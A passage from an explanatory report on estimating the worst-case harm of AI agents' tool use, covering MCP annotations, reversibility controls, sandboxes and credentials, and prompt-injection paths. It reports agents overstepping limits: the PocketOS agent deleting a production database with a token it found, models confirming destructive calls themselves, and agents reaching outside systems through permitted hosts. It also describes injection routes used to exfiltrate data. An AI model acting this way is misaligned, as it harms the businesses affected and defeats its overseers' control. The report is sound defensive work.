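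Many agents save notes for later tasks, so memory is one of the things they can change. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a design for a harness that checks an agent's actions against a policy, lists the exposure of sensitive information from memory in later tasks as a threat. False information can persist in the same way. If an agent wrongly notes that a customer is entitled to free returns, that note can affect decisions for months after someone has corrected the customer's record.

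A log of tool calls often contains names, addresses and message text. Companies deliberately make logs hard to edit so that nobody can hide what happened. This helps after an incident but makes it harder to erase a customer's data on request. Tool arguments can also reach logs outside the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, allows a server to have chosen arguments copied into the headers of a web request. It warns developers against doing this with passwords or personal data, because proxies and load balancers along the way can see the headers.

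Search indexes hold their own copies of text, so a deleted document may still turn up in search results until the index updates. Queues hold messages for other programs to process later, and restoring a record doesn't remove a message that is waiting. Automations are rules that run when a record changes. For example, setting an order's status to "delivered" might send the customer a request for a review. Changing the status back doesn't recall the request, and may trigger another automation.

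### Following one write through its dependants

An engineer can find most of these effects by tracing one write at a time:

1. Create a test record and use the agent's tool to write a value that exists nowhere else, such as an invented street name.
2. Ask the owner of the affected system which programs copy the record, receive a notice when it changes or run a rule on it, and how often. Ask the owners of those programs the same question.
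3. Wait until the slowest of these programs has run, then search every system for the value, including logs, inboxes and the agent's memory.
4. Restore the old value in the way the company would after a real mistake.
5. Wait and search again. Whatever still contains the value is beyond the reach of the undo.

A branch of the search ends when no further system receives the data or when the data leaves the company. In the second case, the engineer should mark the branch as irreversible. Not every dependant is worth tracing for every field, so it makes sense to start with the fields that determine where money, goods or messages go.

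At the online shop, an engineer changes the address on a test order to "Zebrafinch Lane". Within seconds the new address is in the order and in the customer's record. A minute later it is in the order system's packing queue, which prints the labels for the warehouse, and the order system has emailed the customer about the change. By the next morning the address has also reached the marketing platform.

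The engineer then restores the order from its history, which corrects the address on the order. The restore function only changes orders, so the customer's record still has Zebrafinch Lane, and the marketing platform receives the wrong address again that night. The printed label is still on the parcel. Fully undoing the change in software requires corrections in two systems, and those corrections aren't enough once the courier has collected the parcel.

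### What MCP's annotations declare

MCP lets a server attach some of this information to its tools. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no annotations, called hints, and the value a client (the software on the agent's side) should assume if a hint is missing.

| Annotation | Question it answers | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
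| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they destroy something and not only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside systems or people? | Yes |

A client that follows the default annotation values assumes that a tool without annotations may destroy data, do more harm if called again, and contact unknown outside parties.

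None of the four annotations indicates whether an action can be undone. Sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, so a developer could accurately mark an email tool as non-destructive, although nobody can take the email back. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion changes nothing, but the first may still be permanent. Trofimov and Novikov also point out that no annotation covers whether a tool's effects can be compensated, held back or looked up afterwards.

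The current specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. While the project was still debating the annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a client could do with a flag that it can't trust. It can at least act safely on warnings from any server, since a false "destructive" label only makes the client ask the user an unnecessary question. But a false "read-only" label may remove the only check before a deletion, so a client should accept that label only from servers it has good reason to trust. For a guarantee, the blog post recommends network controls or sandboxes.

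### How often annotations are present and correct

Trofimov and Novikov asked 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry for their tool lists in July 2026, and 4,838 of them returned a total of 98,291 tools. About 26% of the tools had no annotations, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four annotation fields for each one. Without that publisher, 47% had none. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 59% of 2,766 tools on a random sample of servers had no annotations. In that sample, 72 servers annotated all their tools, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. Around half of MCP tools appear to have no annotations, and whether a tool has any seems to depend mostly on who published it.

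Dangerous tools appear to have worse safeguards. Only 3.1% of the tools in the July census declared a destructive operation. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server, though their sample gives a wide range, from 43% to 88%.

There is less evidence about whether the labels are correct. Of the destructive tools that Yao and colleagues' program flagged, about 5% were labeled read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including the destructive tools that the program missed raises this to at least 11%. Some of those labels may be correct under MCP's definition, since Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and MCP does not.

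Even a correct annotation often has no effect. Yao and colleagues traced an ordinary tool call through 41 open-source hosts (applications and programming kits that run agents). In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some of those hosts asked the user regardless of the label, and the rest ignored it. An engineer making an inventory can use an annotation as a reason to look at a tool sooner, but not as a substitute for testing it.

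### The shift from reading to acting

The largest study of MCP tools, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), suggests that agents increasingly have tools that change things. It covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which access and read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Fourteen human raters labelled 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the model's labels.

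Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mostly because developers adopted general tools for controlling a browser or computer. Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, so the change is more in what people install than in what they publish. Servers that can make payments are still a small group, but grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a server only to read data would therefore still add to the count for its action tools. The categories also differ from the classes in this section. An internet search counts as perception even if the query contains a patient's name, while editing a file in a versioned folder and transferring cryptocurrency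 both count as action. Stein leaves reversibility to future work. The trend is still a good reason to sort the tools now, because a company that installed its agent's tools a year ago may have had far fewer writes to worry about then.

### Controls that make a write reversible

If a write fails the tests, the company can often change the system around it. Each way of doing so has a price.

With **delayed deletion**, the system hides a deleted record but keeps it for a fixed period, say 30 days, before erasing it. During that time, a restore takes minutes. The control fails the second test if the agent's credential can erase the record early or shorten the period. Delayed deletion also uses more storage and keeps data that someone may have wanted gone, including personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase.

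**Versioned storage** makes changes reversible by keeping the old value whenever a program writes a new one. It adds almost no delay to the agent's work, so it is the best option for most records. However, someone has to notice the mistake and choose the right version, which can take days when a thousand wrong changes are mixed with legitimate ones.

**Drafts and holds** keep an effect inside the company for a while, so it is easy to cancel. The agent writes an email but a separate program sends it ten minutes later, or the agent reserves a room with a booking that expires unless someone confirms it. The delay helps little if nobody checks the draft before it is sent. It also makes every customer wait ten minutes longer for an email. Trofimov and Novikov add that some work can't be staged, since an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to learn how the other side will react.

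**Approval** means that a person decides whether a write goes ahead. This reduces the number of bad writes but doesn't make any of them reversible, since an approved email is as permanent as any other. The decision has to come from outside the model, but many tools instead require an argument such as "confirm", which the model can set itself. Yao and colleagues asked six programs to delete a note through such a tool. In five of them, the model supplied the confirmation without asking anyone. The sixth, a coding agent running without a user present, blocked the call because nobody could approve it.

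An approval requirement also has to hold when the request can't reach the user. MCP lets a server request approval through the host, but not every host passes the request on. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that request approval by default. When the host can't relay the request, 30 of them run anyway, 100 accept a flag from the model instead, and only 38 refuse to run. Refusing is safer, but if every destructive tool did so in this situation, 71% of the pairings of a destructive tool with one of the study's 25 applications would end in a refusal.

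The main drawback of requiring approval is that it takes users' attention. By default, 61% of those pairings have no enforced approval. If every application asked about any tool that isn't marked as safe, the share would fall to about 5%, but users would also be asked in 83% of the pairings where a flagged tool turned out not to be destructive, up from 33%. These percentages count combinations of software, not calls, so they don't measure how many questions a person would see in a day. They suggest that most careful-sounding defaults would produce many false alarms, and people who see many false alarms stop reading them.

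Estimating review time helps a company decide which actions a person should check. If the online shop's agent sends 300 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approving them all takes two and a half hours a day. If 20 refunds a day exceed 100 euros and each takes a minute to check, approving those takes 20 minutes. The reviewer should see the exact arguments of the call, such as the amount and the recipient, rather than the agent's summary of the planned action.

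### The shop's six tools, classified

| Tool | Class | Technical undo | What remains after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_help | Read | Nothing to undo | The search terms in a log |
| get_customer | Read | Nothing to undo | Customer data at the model provider |
| update_order | Change, in two systems; sends an automatic email | Within minutes, from the order history | The email, and any parcel already on its way |
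| issue_refund | Send outside (money) | None the shop can carry out alone | The loss, unless the customer pays it back |
| send_email | Send outside | None | The message, and whatever the reader does with it |
| http_fetch | Read by design, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Anything the address disclosed or triggered |

The order history passes all three tests. It holds the old values, the agent's key lets it change orders but not delete their history, and a staff member can restore an entry in minutes. The customer's record has no such history, so the staff member has to copy the old address back from the order.

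A refund is hard to recover because the money is already in someone else's account. The payment provider's event log records the refund but can't reverse it. The shop can ask the customer to return the money, but that takes days and depends on the customer's goodwill. A short hold before the provider sends each refund would help more than extra logging.

The entry for get_customer describes only the tool, but the tool's credential also permits updating customer records. The inventory needs a second row for that change, which no read tool should be able to make. The engineer can't complete the row for http_fetch here either, because its class depends on the address the model chooses.

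## Why an open-ended tool set leaves the impact unknown

The shop's engineer could complete every row of the inventory except the one for http_fetch. That gap alone prevents an estimate of the blast radius, because the missing row might contain the worst action or nothing worse than the actions already listed.

### From a missing row to a missing maximum

In the formula from the first section, the blast radius *B* is a maximum over the sequences of actions that the reach *R* and the time *T* allow. Suppose an engineer has listed part of the reach and calls that part *R*₀. The agent could carry out the worst sequence on this list, so *B* is at least that bad. The list gives no upper limit, because an unlisted action might do far more harm. For an upper limit, the engineer needs a set *R*⁺ that certainly contains all of *R*, even if it also contains actions the agent can't take. Adding actions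 to a set never lowers its maximum, so:

$$\max_{s \,\in\, S(R_0,\,T)} H(s) \;\le\; B \;\le\; \max_{s \,\in\, S(R^+,\,T)} H(s)$$

A tool is open-ended if nobody can list its possible effects from its definition. With such a tool, *R*₀ stays incomplete. Unless something other than the tool list limits the agent, the only safe choice for *R*⁺ is everything a computer on the internet could do, which is useless as an estimate.

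The impact of an open-ended tool depends on what it can reach, so its definition alone doesn't show whether the impact is large or small. A shell accepts endlessly many commands, but if it runs in a sandbox with a copy of some public code and no network or keys, the worst likely outcome is a ruined copy and some wasted computing time. On an administrator's laptop, a shell with the same definition might be able to erase a company's servers. An engineer who writes "very high" in the row for http_fetch is therefore guessing just as much as one who writes "low". The entry should be "unknown", with a note on what somebody would have to find out or restrict.

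Stopping the agent sooner doesn't make the impact known. If the agent can take at most *n* actions before someone stops it, and the total harm *B* is the sum of the harms from each action, then *B* is at most *n* times the greatest harm a single action can do. With an open-ended tool, nobody knows that greatest harm, so the limit on *B* is unknown even when *n* is one.

Ordinary programs rarely raise this difficulty, because someone who knows what the program is for can write its access rules. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of SELinux, which administrators use to restrict what each Linux process can request from the operating system. A language model, by contrast, "represents all possible programs at once", since it can compute so many different functions. Often the only person available to set the rules is a user who typed a request in plain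 language and may know nothing about security.

### General-purpose tools

The most obvious way to make a tool set open-ended is to include a tool that can do almost anything. A shell can run a program that the model has just written. A browser can press any button on any site where its user is logged in. A free-form query tool lets the model run any query that the database account permits. Even a web-request tool, which looks the most harmless of these, can leak data through web addresses, and it may reach pages inside the company's network that have no password because nobody expected outsiders there.

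A single shell or browser can replace hundreds of separate tools that an agent working across many services would otherwise need, one for each operation. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), current agent frameworks act mostly through general-purpose tools for this reason.

Stein's study of published MCP tools shows the same preference. General-purpose tools, which work in unrestricted environments such as the open web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the study period, although their share of published servers stayed near 21%. About 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act, for example by controlling a browser or running arbitrary code. Tools that only read data were mostly narrow. So the tools whose effects are hardest to list can usually also change things. Stein's fitted curve levels off at 55% of downloads, but the interval runs from 50% to 100%, so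 how far the trend will go is largely unknown.

### Tools that arrive while the agent is running

Even a set of only narrow tools is open-ended if the agent can get new ones after someone has written the list. *TheMCPCompany* replaces the usual handful of general-purpose tools with more than 18,000 task-specific ones. The agent starts without the relevant tools in view, so it uses a tool finder to search the catalogue and can then call the tools the search returns.

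An inventory for such an agent has to cover the whole catalogue, since a search could return any tool in it. Listing 18,000 entries is tedious, but a program could do much of the work. If outsiders can add tools to the catalogue, even a complete list can soon go out of date. The list can also go out of date when a server that the agent already uses adds a tool or rewrites the description of an existing one.

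Some agents can install tools for themselves. Dehghantanha describes a malicious "Calculator" plugin that waits for a certain prompt and then acts with the agent's privileges. Its code can use any key the agent holds, including for operations that none of the agent's earlier tools offered. For example, such a plugin could easily exploit the shop's unused payout permission.

### Credentials the agent finds for itself

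Listing every credential is manageable on a server set up for the agent, but many coding agents work on a developer's own computer, among years of old scripts and configuration files. An agent that can read files and run commands can use any key it finds, and each key adds everything it permits to *R*. Dehghantanha lists over-broad tokens as a typical precondition for attacks that move from one cloud service to the next. In an accident in April 2026, an agent made the same move with no attacker involved.

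### The PocketOS deletion

The nine-second deletion described in earlier sections happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post that PocketOS's founder, Crane, published on 25 April 2026, the day after the accident.

The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. This required an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

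Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. The agent sent a single request with the token, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup he could still restore was three months old.

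When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the events. The agent also quoted its standing rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The rule was text in the model's input, and Railway's servers had no record of it.

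The next morning, people came to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data.

By 27 April, Crane had announced the recovery of the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both companies confirm it, and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepping in. Some copy had therefore survived the agent's call. In the previous section's terms, the recovery time was finite all along, but nobody at PocketOS could have entered it in an inventory because they didn't know about the copy.

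*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's account of the accident. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their projects, already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. After the accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions and delayed the deletion of backups.

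The difference between the two routes was public. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the dashboard. The API documentation also described the deletion as permanent. A careful reader could have discovered the danger, but only by thinking to check whether a domain token could affect volumes.

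### What is settled and what is still in dispute

PocketOS and Railway agree that Railway restored the deleted data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". The reports of permanent loss are out of date. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still refers to "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery. PocketOS and its customers did suffer a long outage and a great deal of manual work.

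Some accounts also get the credential wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the credential a password and the deletion command "unauthenticated". Crane and Railway both describe a Railway API token, and Abdelwahab states that the request was authenticated. If the command had been unauthenticated, adding a login check would be a simple repair, but a login check would have let this request through because the token was valid.

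Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about how narrow the token could have been. Crane says that every Railway token is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that this one covered the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment and should have made the choice more obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to restrict which operations it permits. Even the narrowest token for managing a live product's domains would presumably have to work in production, so it might have allowed the same deletion.

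Abdelwahab writes that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", and the people involved lacked one too. An inventory based on the agent's tools would have listed reading files and running commands, but nobody would have thought to add a row for deleting the production database.

### Limiting the enclosure instead of the tool list

An engineer can't list everything a shell might do, but can limit what it has access to. The enclosure is the set of limits that software outside the model enforces, such as credentials, network rules and sandboxes. An engineer can use it to determine the set *R*⁺, which an upper limit on harm requires, without predicting what the model will choose.

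Instructions in a prompt can't reliably limit an agent to a fixed set of tools. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an experiment with a proxy, a program placed between an agent and its MCP tools. When only the prompt controlled which tools the model used, the rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate but still left it between 4% and 37%. When the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw them, the rate was zero. That result follows from the design, and it doesn't show that the remaining tools were safe.

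Four kinds of limit are in common use, and each has a different gap.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool list | The functions the model can call | Everything an open-ended tool on the list can do |
| Narrow credential | The operations a service will carry out for that key | Other keys within reach, and services that need no key |
| Network allowlist | The hosts the agent's machine can contact | Every operation those hosts offer, and whatever they pass on |
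| Sandbox | The files and programs the agent's code can touch | Permitted connections, and flaws in the sandbox |

A fixed tool list works well if every tool on it is narrow. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that each tool declare its scope, side effects and level of risk, and that an agent receive only the tools its current task needs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the model can see as authority it already has, so a high-risk tool should appear only when the task requires it and someone has authorised its use. Limiting tools this way makes a bad call less likely at any given moment, but the worst case for the whole deployment still has to include every tool that could appear.

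Railway's MCP server gives agents predefined tools, but an agent that also has a shell can ignore them and call the raw API with any token it finds on the disk, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's conclusion that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

A narrow credential is usually the most precise limit because the service that holds the data enforces it, but it doesn't limit what an agent can do with other keys. A staging-only key would not have contained the PocketOS agent while an account-wide token was in another file.

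**A network allowlist** names the hosts a machine may contact and blocks the rest. It would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if Railway's API had not been on the list. But an agent that deploys software to Railway needs that host, and a request to change a domain goes to the same address as a request to delete a volume. An agent can also use a permitted host to reach systems that nobody intended it to reach. *Subjects, Not Authors* recounts how agents in an OpenAI test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents had no direct internet access, but they used a package mirror they were allowed to contact as one step in the route.

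A sandbox containing only the staging project's files would have hidden the token, provided that the unrelated file was outside the project. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* recommends combining isolated execution with restricted outgoing connections, so that a manipulated tool result can't lead to a second attack elsewhere. It also recommends that the agent give up its permissions, memory access and tools after each subtask, so that they aren't available if something fails later.

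The limits work best together, because an action the agent takes directly has to get past all of them:

$$R^+ = R_{\text{tools}} \cap R_{\text{keys}} \cap R_{\text{network}} \cap R_{\text{sandbox}}$$

Each set contains the actions that one limit would permit. The analyst still has to trace and add any effects that a permitted service then causes in other systems. An open-ended tool can have a known worst case if the limits around it are tight enough. At PocketOS, a sandbox without stray keys and a token that worked only in staging would together have confined the damage to staging, even though the agent had a shell.

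The enclosure must also actually be in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests run on machines the company had believed were offline. An engineer should therefore try a forbidden connection and a forbidden operation from inside the enclosure before relying on it in an estimate.

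### Whether such bounds are too coarse

A sceptic could still doubt that this helps. An enclosure with enough room for useful work may yield a worst case such as "the agent could destroy everything in the order database", which is too vague and alarming to guide anyone. A tighter enclosure makes the worst case less alarming but stops the agent from doing its job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives this doubt some support, since nobody can write exactly the right permissions for tasks that aren't known in advance. So does a small test by Adam and colleagues, in which a single fixed sandbox around a server did no better than no protection.

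But a loose bound can still settle a decision. If the worst an agent can do is ruin a test database that takes an hour to rebuild, the company can let it work without studying every command it might run. If the worst is the loss of all orders, the company knows which credential to narrow or which backup to move. Such a result isn't always obvious beforehand. At PocketOS, "this agent can delete the production database" would have been a very coarse finding, but Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

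Limiting an agent's access reduces its usefulness more in some jobs than in others. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper about an open-source agent that browses, reads files and runs tools, argues that least privilege preserves the agent's utility while limiting the damage from a mistaken plan. That seems right for an agent with a narrow job, which rarely needs the access it loses. The argument is less convincing for a research assistant that may have to read any website, or a coding agent that installs unfamiliar packages every day.

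For those agents, it can help to divide the work. One agent reads the open web but has no keys or private data. Another has the keys and accepts only results in a fixed format, such as a price or a date. This addresses a danger the *Lifecycle* survey singles out, where an instruction enters through a tool that reads web pages and private data then leaves through a tool that sends email. Dividing an agent takes engineering time, and some tasks don't divide well.

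A few agents will still have no useful bound on the harm they could do. A personal assistant may control a browser in which its owner is logged in to a bank, an employer's systems and a private mailbox. The owner is relying on harm being unlikely, without knowing how bad it could be. That may be a reasonable choice for one person, but a company should hesitate to make it for its customers.

### Closing the shop's list

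The online shop still has to deal with http_fetch and the unused payout permission.

Nearly all the shop's parcels travel with two carriers, so the engineer replaces http_fetch with a version that reads only their tracking pages. The model supplies only a carrier name and a tracking number. The tool's code checks that the number contains only letters and digits, then builds the address itself. A network allowlist on the agent's server now contains nine hosts, one for each carrier and one for each of the seven services already on the list. If a bug in the tool's code or a redirect from a carrier's page sends a request to any other host, the allowlist blocks it.

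The drawback of the change is that the agent now has to pass questions about one parcel in about twenty to a staff member, because those parcels go with some other carrier. The carrier pages that the agent still reads are external text and could contain a prompt injection. The new limits restrict where a manipulated agent could send data, but they don't prevent the manipulation.

For payments, the head of finance gives the agent its own refund-only key. The engineer then deletes the old shared key from the agent's server, searches the machine for copies, and finds one in a test script from the previous year. Without that search, the engineer would have had to keep the payout row in the inventory.

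| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | Refunds and payouts | Refunds only |
| First parcel carrier | One of countless possible addresses | Tracking lookups |
| Second parcel carrier | One of countless possible addresses | Tracking lookups |
| Any other web address | Reachable, effects unknown | Blocked by the network rule |

The engineer uses the agent's server to request a page on an unlisted site and to attempt a one-cent payout with the new key. Both attempts fail. The inventory now has nine direct services and one indirect one, and every row can be completed. The worst case may be no smaller, since the agent can still refund orders that it shouldn't and email any address, but the shop can now work out how much harm that could do.

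## Estimating the worst case from single actions and combinations

Once the shop has filled in every row of its inventory, it can estimate how much harm its agent could do. The easiest case to estimate is a single operation that the agent repeats until someone stops it.

### One operation, repeated

The engineer takes the worst call the operation allows, multiplies its harm by the number of calls the agent can make in the available time, and checks whether something runs out first:

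$$E = \min(h \times r \times T,\; L)$$

Here *h* is the harm from the worst call, *r* is the number of calls per hour, *T* is the number of hours until someone stops the agent, and *L* is a hard limit, such as an account balance or the number of records in a database.

The shop's payment provider refuses any refund above $200 and accepts at most 30 refunds an hour from the agent's key. If someone in the finance team notices a run of wrong refunds after four hours and revokes the key, the agent could already have made 120 refunds of $200 each, so the exposure is at most $24,000.

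Without the two caps, the loss would end only when the agent ran out of orders to refund. The shop has 40,000 refundable orders worth $60 on average, for a total of $2.4 million, a hundred times the capped figure. Refunding them all in four hours takes about three calls a second. That is too fast for one conversation, but the harness runs a copy of the agent for every customer who writes in, and the copies share one key.

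The average price is right for the uncapped calculation because the worst sequence refunds every order. With the caps, the agent can make only 120 refunds, and in the worst sequence they all go to orders worth $200 or more.

The $24,000 figure depends on details that are easy to get wrong. A cap of 30 refunds per conversation would not limit the total, because the agent holds many conversations at once. If the provider's counter resets at the top of each hour, a four-hour period that starts at 9:59 includes parts of five clock hours, so the agent can make 150 refunds, worth $30,000.

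The detection time can change the result far more than that. Four hours may be realistic on a weekday, but if nobody looks at refunds from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, *T* is 62 hours and the exposure is $372,000. The estimate should use the longest gap that occurs in practice. The shop could also ask the provider to suspend the key after every 150 refunds until someone in finance renews it. That would set *L* to $30,000, even over a long holiday.

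### Why money, data and outages need separate columns

The engineer repeats the calculation for the other tools that handle customer data or change something. The shop has 1,500 paid orders waiting in its warehouse, and update_order could put a wrong address on all of them. If the parcels leave before anyone notices, the shop loses goods worth $90,000. If someone notices in time, the warehouse stops shipping while staff restore the addresses. At two minutes per order, that is 50 hours of work, or ten hours for five people.

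| Operation | Money | Personal data | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| issue_refund | $24,000 | None | None |
| update_order | $90,000 of goods | None | 10 hours without shipping |
| get_customer | None | None, while the data stays with the agent | None |
| send_email | Little | Whatever the agent already knows | None |

It is tempting to convert everything to dollars and add it up. One problem is that the largest losses often can't happen together. A parcel that has already left isn't waiting for someone to correct its address, so the two figures for update_order can't both come true in full. For any two kinds of harm *H*₁ and *H*₂, the sum of the separate maxima may overstate the real maximum but never understates it:

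$$\max_s \,[H_1(s) + H_2(s)] \;\le\; \max_s H_1(s) + \max_s H_2(s)$$

A total also requires the engineer to put a price on a leaked customer record, and nobody reading the total can see what that price was. Finally, the losses fall on different people. The shop may decide to risk its own money on refunds, but customers bear much of the harm when their addresses leak, and they had no say in the decision.

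### Tools as a graph

In the table, get_customer does no damage on its own and send_email does little, but together they can send the shop's customer records to a stranger. Reviews of access rights tend to miss this. According to Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, reviewers confirm that each tool has a legitimate purpose but rarely check whether outside text could make the agent call tools in a harmful sequence. Snyk sells security software for this problem, but any method that examines one row at a time has the same gap.

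To find harmful sequences, an engineer can draw the tools as a graph. Each tool is a node, and an arrow runs from one tool to another if something the first returns could end up in the arguments of the other. The engineer marks the nodes that return private data and the nodes that return untrusted text, meaning text that an outsider could have written. The engineer also marks the nodes that send information out of the company and those that write. Every path from a marked source to a marked end is a possible incident:

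| Path starts at | Ends at an outside channel | Ends at a write |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Someone outside receives the data | The data lands where more people or programs can read it |
| Untrusted text | The agent sends an attacker's message in the company's name | The agent changes records as an attacker wishes |

In most agents, almost every possible arrow between tools exists, because the model can copy anything from its input into its next call. The missing arrows are therefore the useful part of the drawing. An arrow is missing if software outside the model fills in an argument, if a tool accepts only a narrow format, or if separate agents handle the two tools.

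Other arrows bypass the current conversation. An agent may save text to a record or to its memory and read it again a week later. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar distinguishes injected instructions that disappear at the end of a session from those that persist in memory and those that spread to other agents through shared data. The graph needs arrows for all of these, or it will show only attacks that begin and end in one conversation.

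Invariant Labs, a research division of Snyk, calls this kind of search toxic flow analysis and has built it into a scanner for MCP servers. Snyk describes a path it found in the code editor Cursor, where the agent could read tickets that anyone could submit to the project tracker Jira, read files on the developer's machine that might contain credentials, and make web requests with data in the address. Invariant Labs found a similar path through GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts an issue in a public repository, and the owner later asks an agent to look through the open issues. The agent reads the attacker's text, fetches data from the owner's private repositories and publishes it in a proposed code change that anyone can read.

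Toxic flow analysis is still a young technique. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) placed it in the consultancy's "Assess" category and described it as in its early stages. The April 2026 update calls it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but keeps the "Assess" rating.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb help estimate the worst case without a drawing. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in content the agent will read, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it out. The outside channel is the easiest of the three to overlook, because an image that loads from the attacker's site or a link that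 the user clicks can carry stolen data, as a web request can.

Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. He thinks the only safe course for users who combine tools themselves is to avoid the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Under this rule, until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session: [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

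| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | Theft and harmful changes |
| Last property | Sending data out | Sending data out or changing anything |
| Unit | The tools an agent combines | One session, with a fresh model input |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant can read the web and hold a customer's private details, but a person has to confirm every booking. A research assistant can read and fill in forms on any website, but its browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins. A coding agent can change production systems, but filters admit only data from trusted authors. An agent may also switch pairs during a session. For example, it can read the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before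 it opens internal systems.

Meta claims that an injection can have no meaningful impact on an agent without access to sensitive systems or data. That is true only if "sensitive" includes everything someone might mind the agent changing. A research assistant with no secrets could still fill public forums with spam. Meta lists both spam and agent mistakes among the threats its rule doesn't cover. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, and an agent with only trusted inputs could have done the same damage while satisfying the rule.

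In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) adopted the rule's name in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, its guidance for organisations that process personal data with agents. The "Rule of 2" appears in the part on risk management, next to the management of risks to people's rights and freedoms. Its use there differs somewhat from Meta's, which is to help developers defend against prompt injection, because a data protection authority is concerned with the people whose data the agent handles. As guidance, the document doesn't by itself make the rule a legal requirement.

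### The shop's paths

The shop's agent has all three properties in every conversation. Customers' messages and the carriers' tracking pages are untrusted text. Some of the results of get_customer are also untrusted, because customers typed their own names and addresses. TRUSTFALL, a proof-of-concept benchmark with 30 invented office scenarios, includes an attack in which an instruction in a user's name field leads an agent to approve a purchase order.

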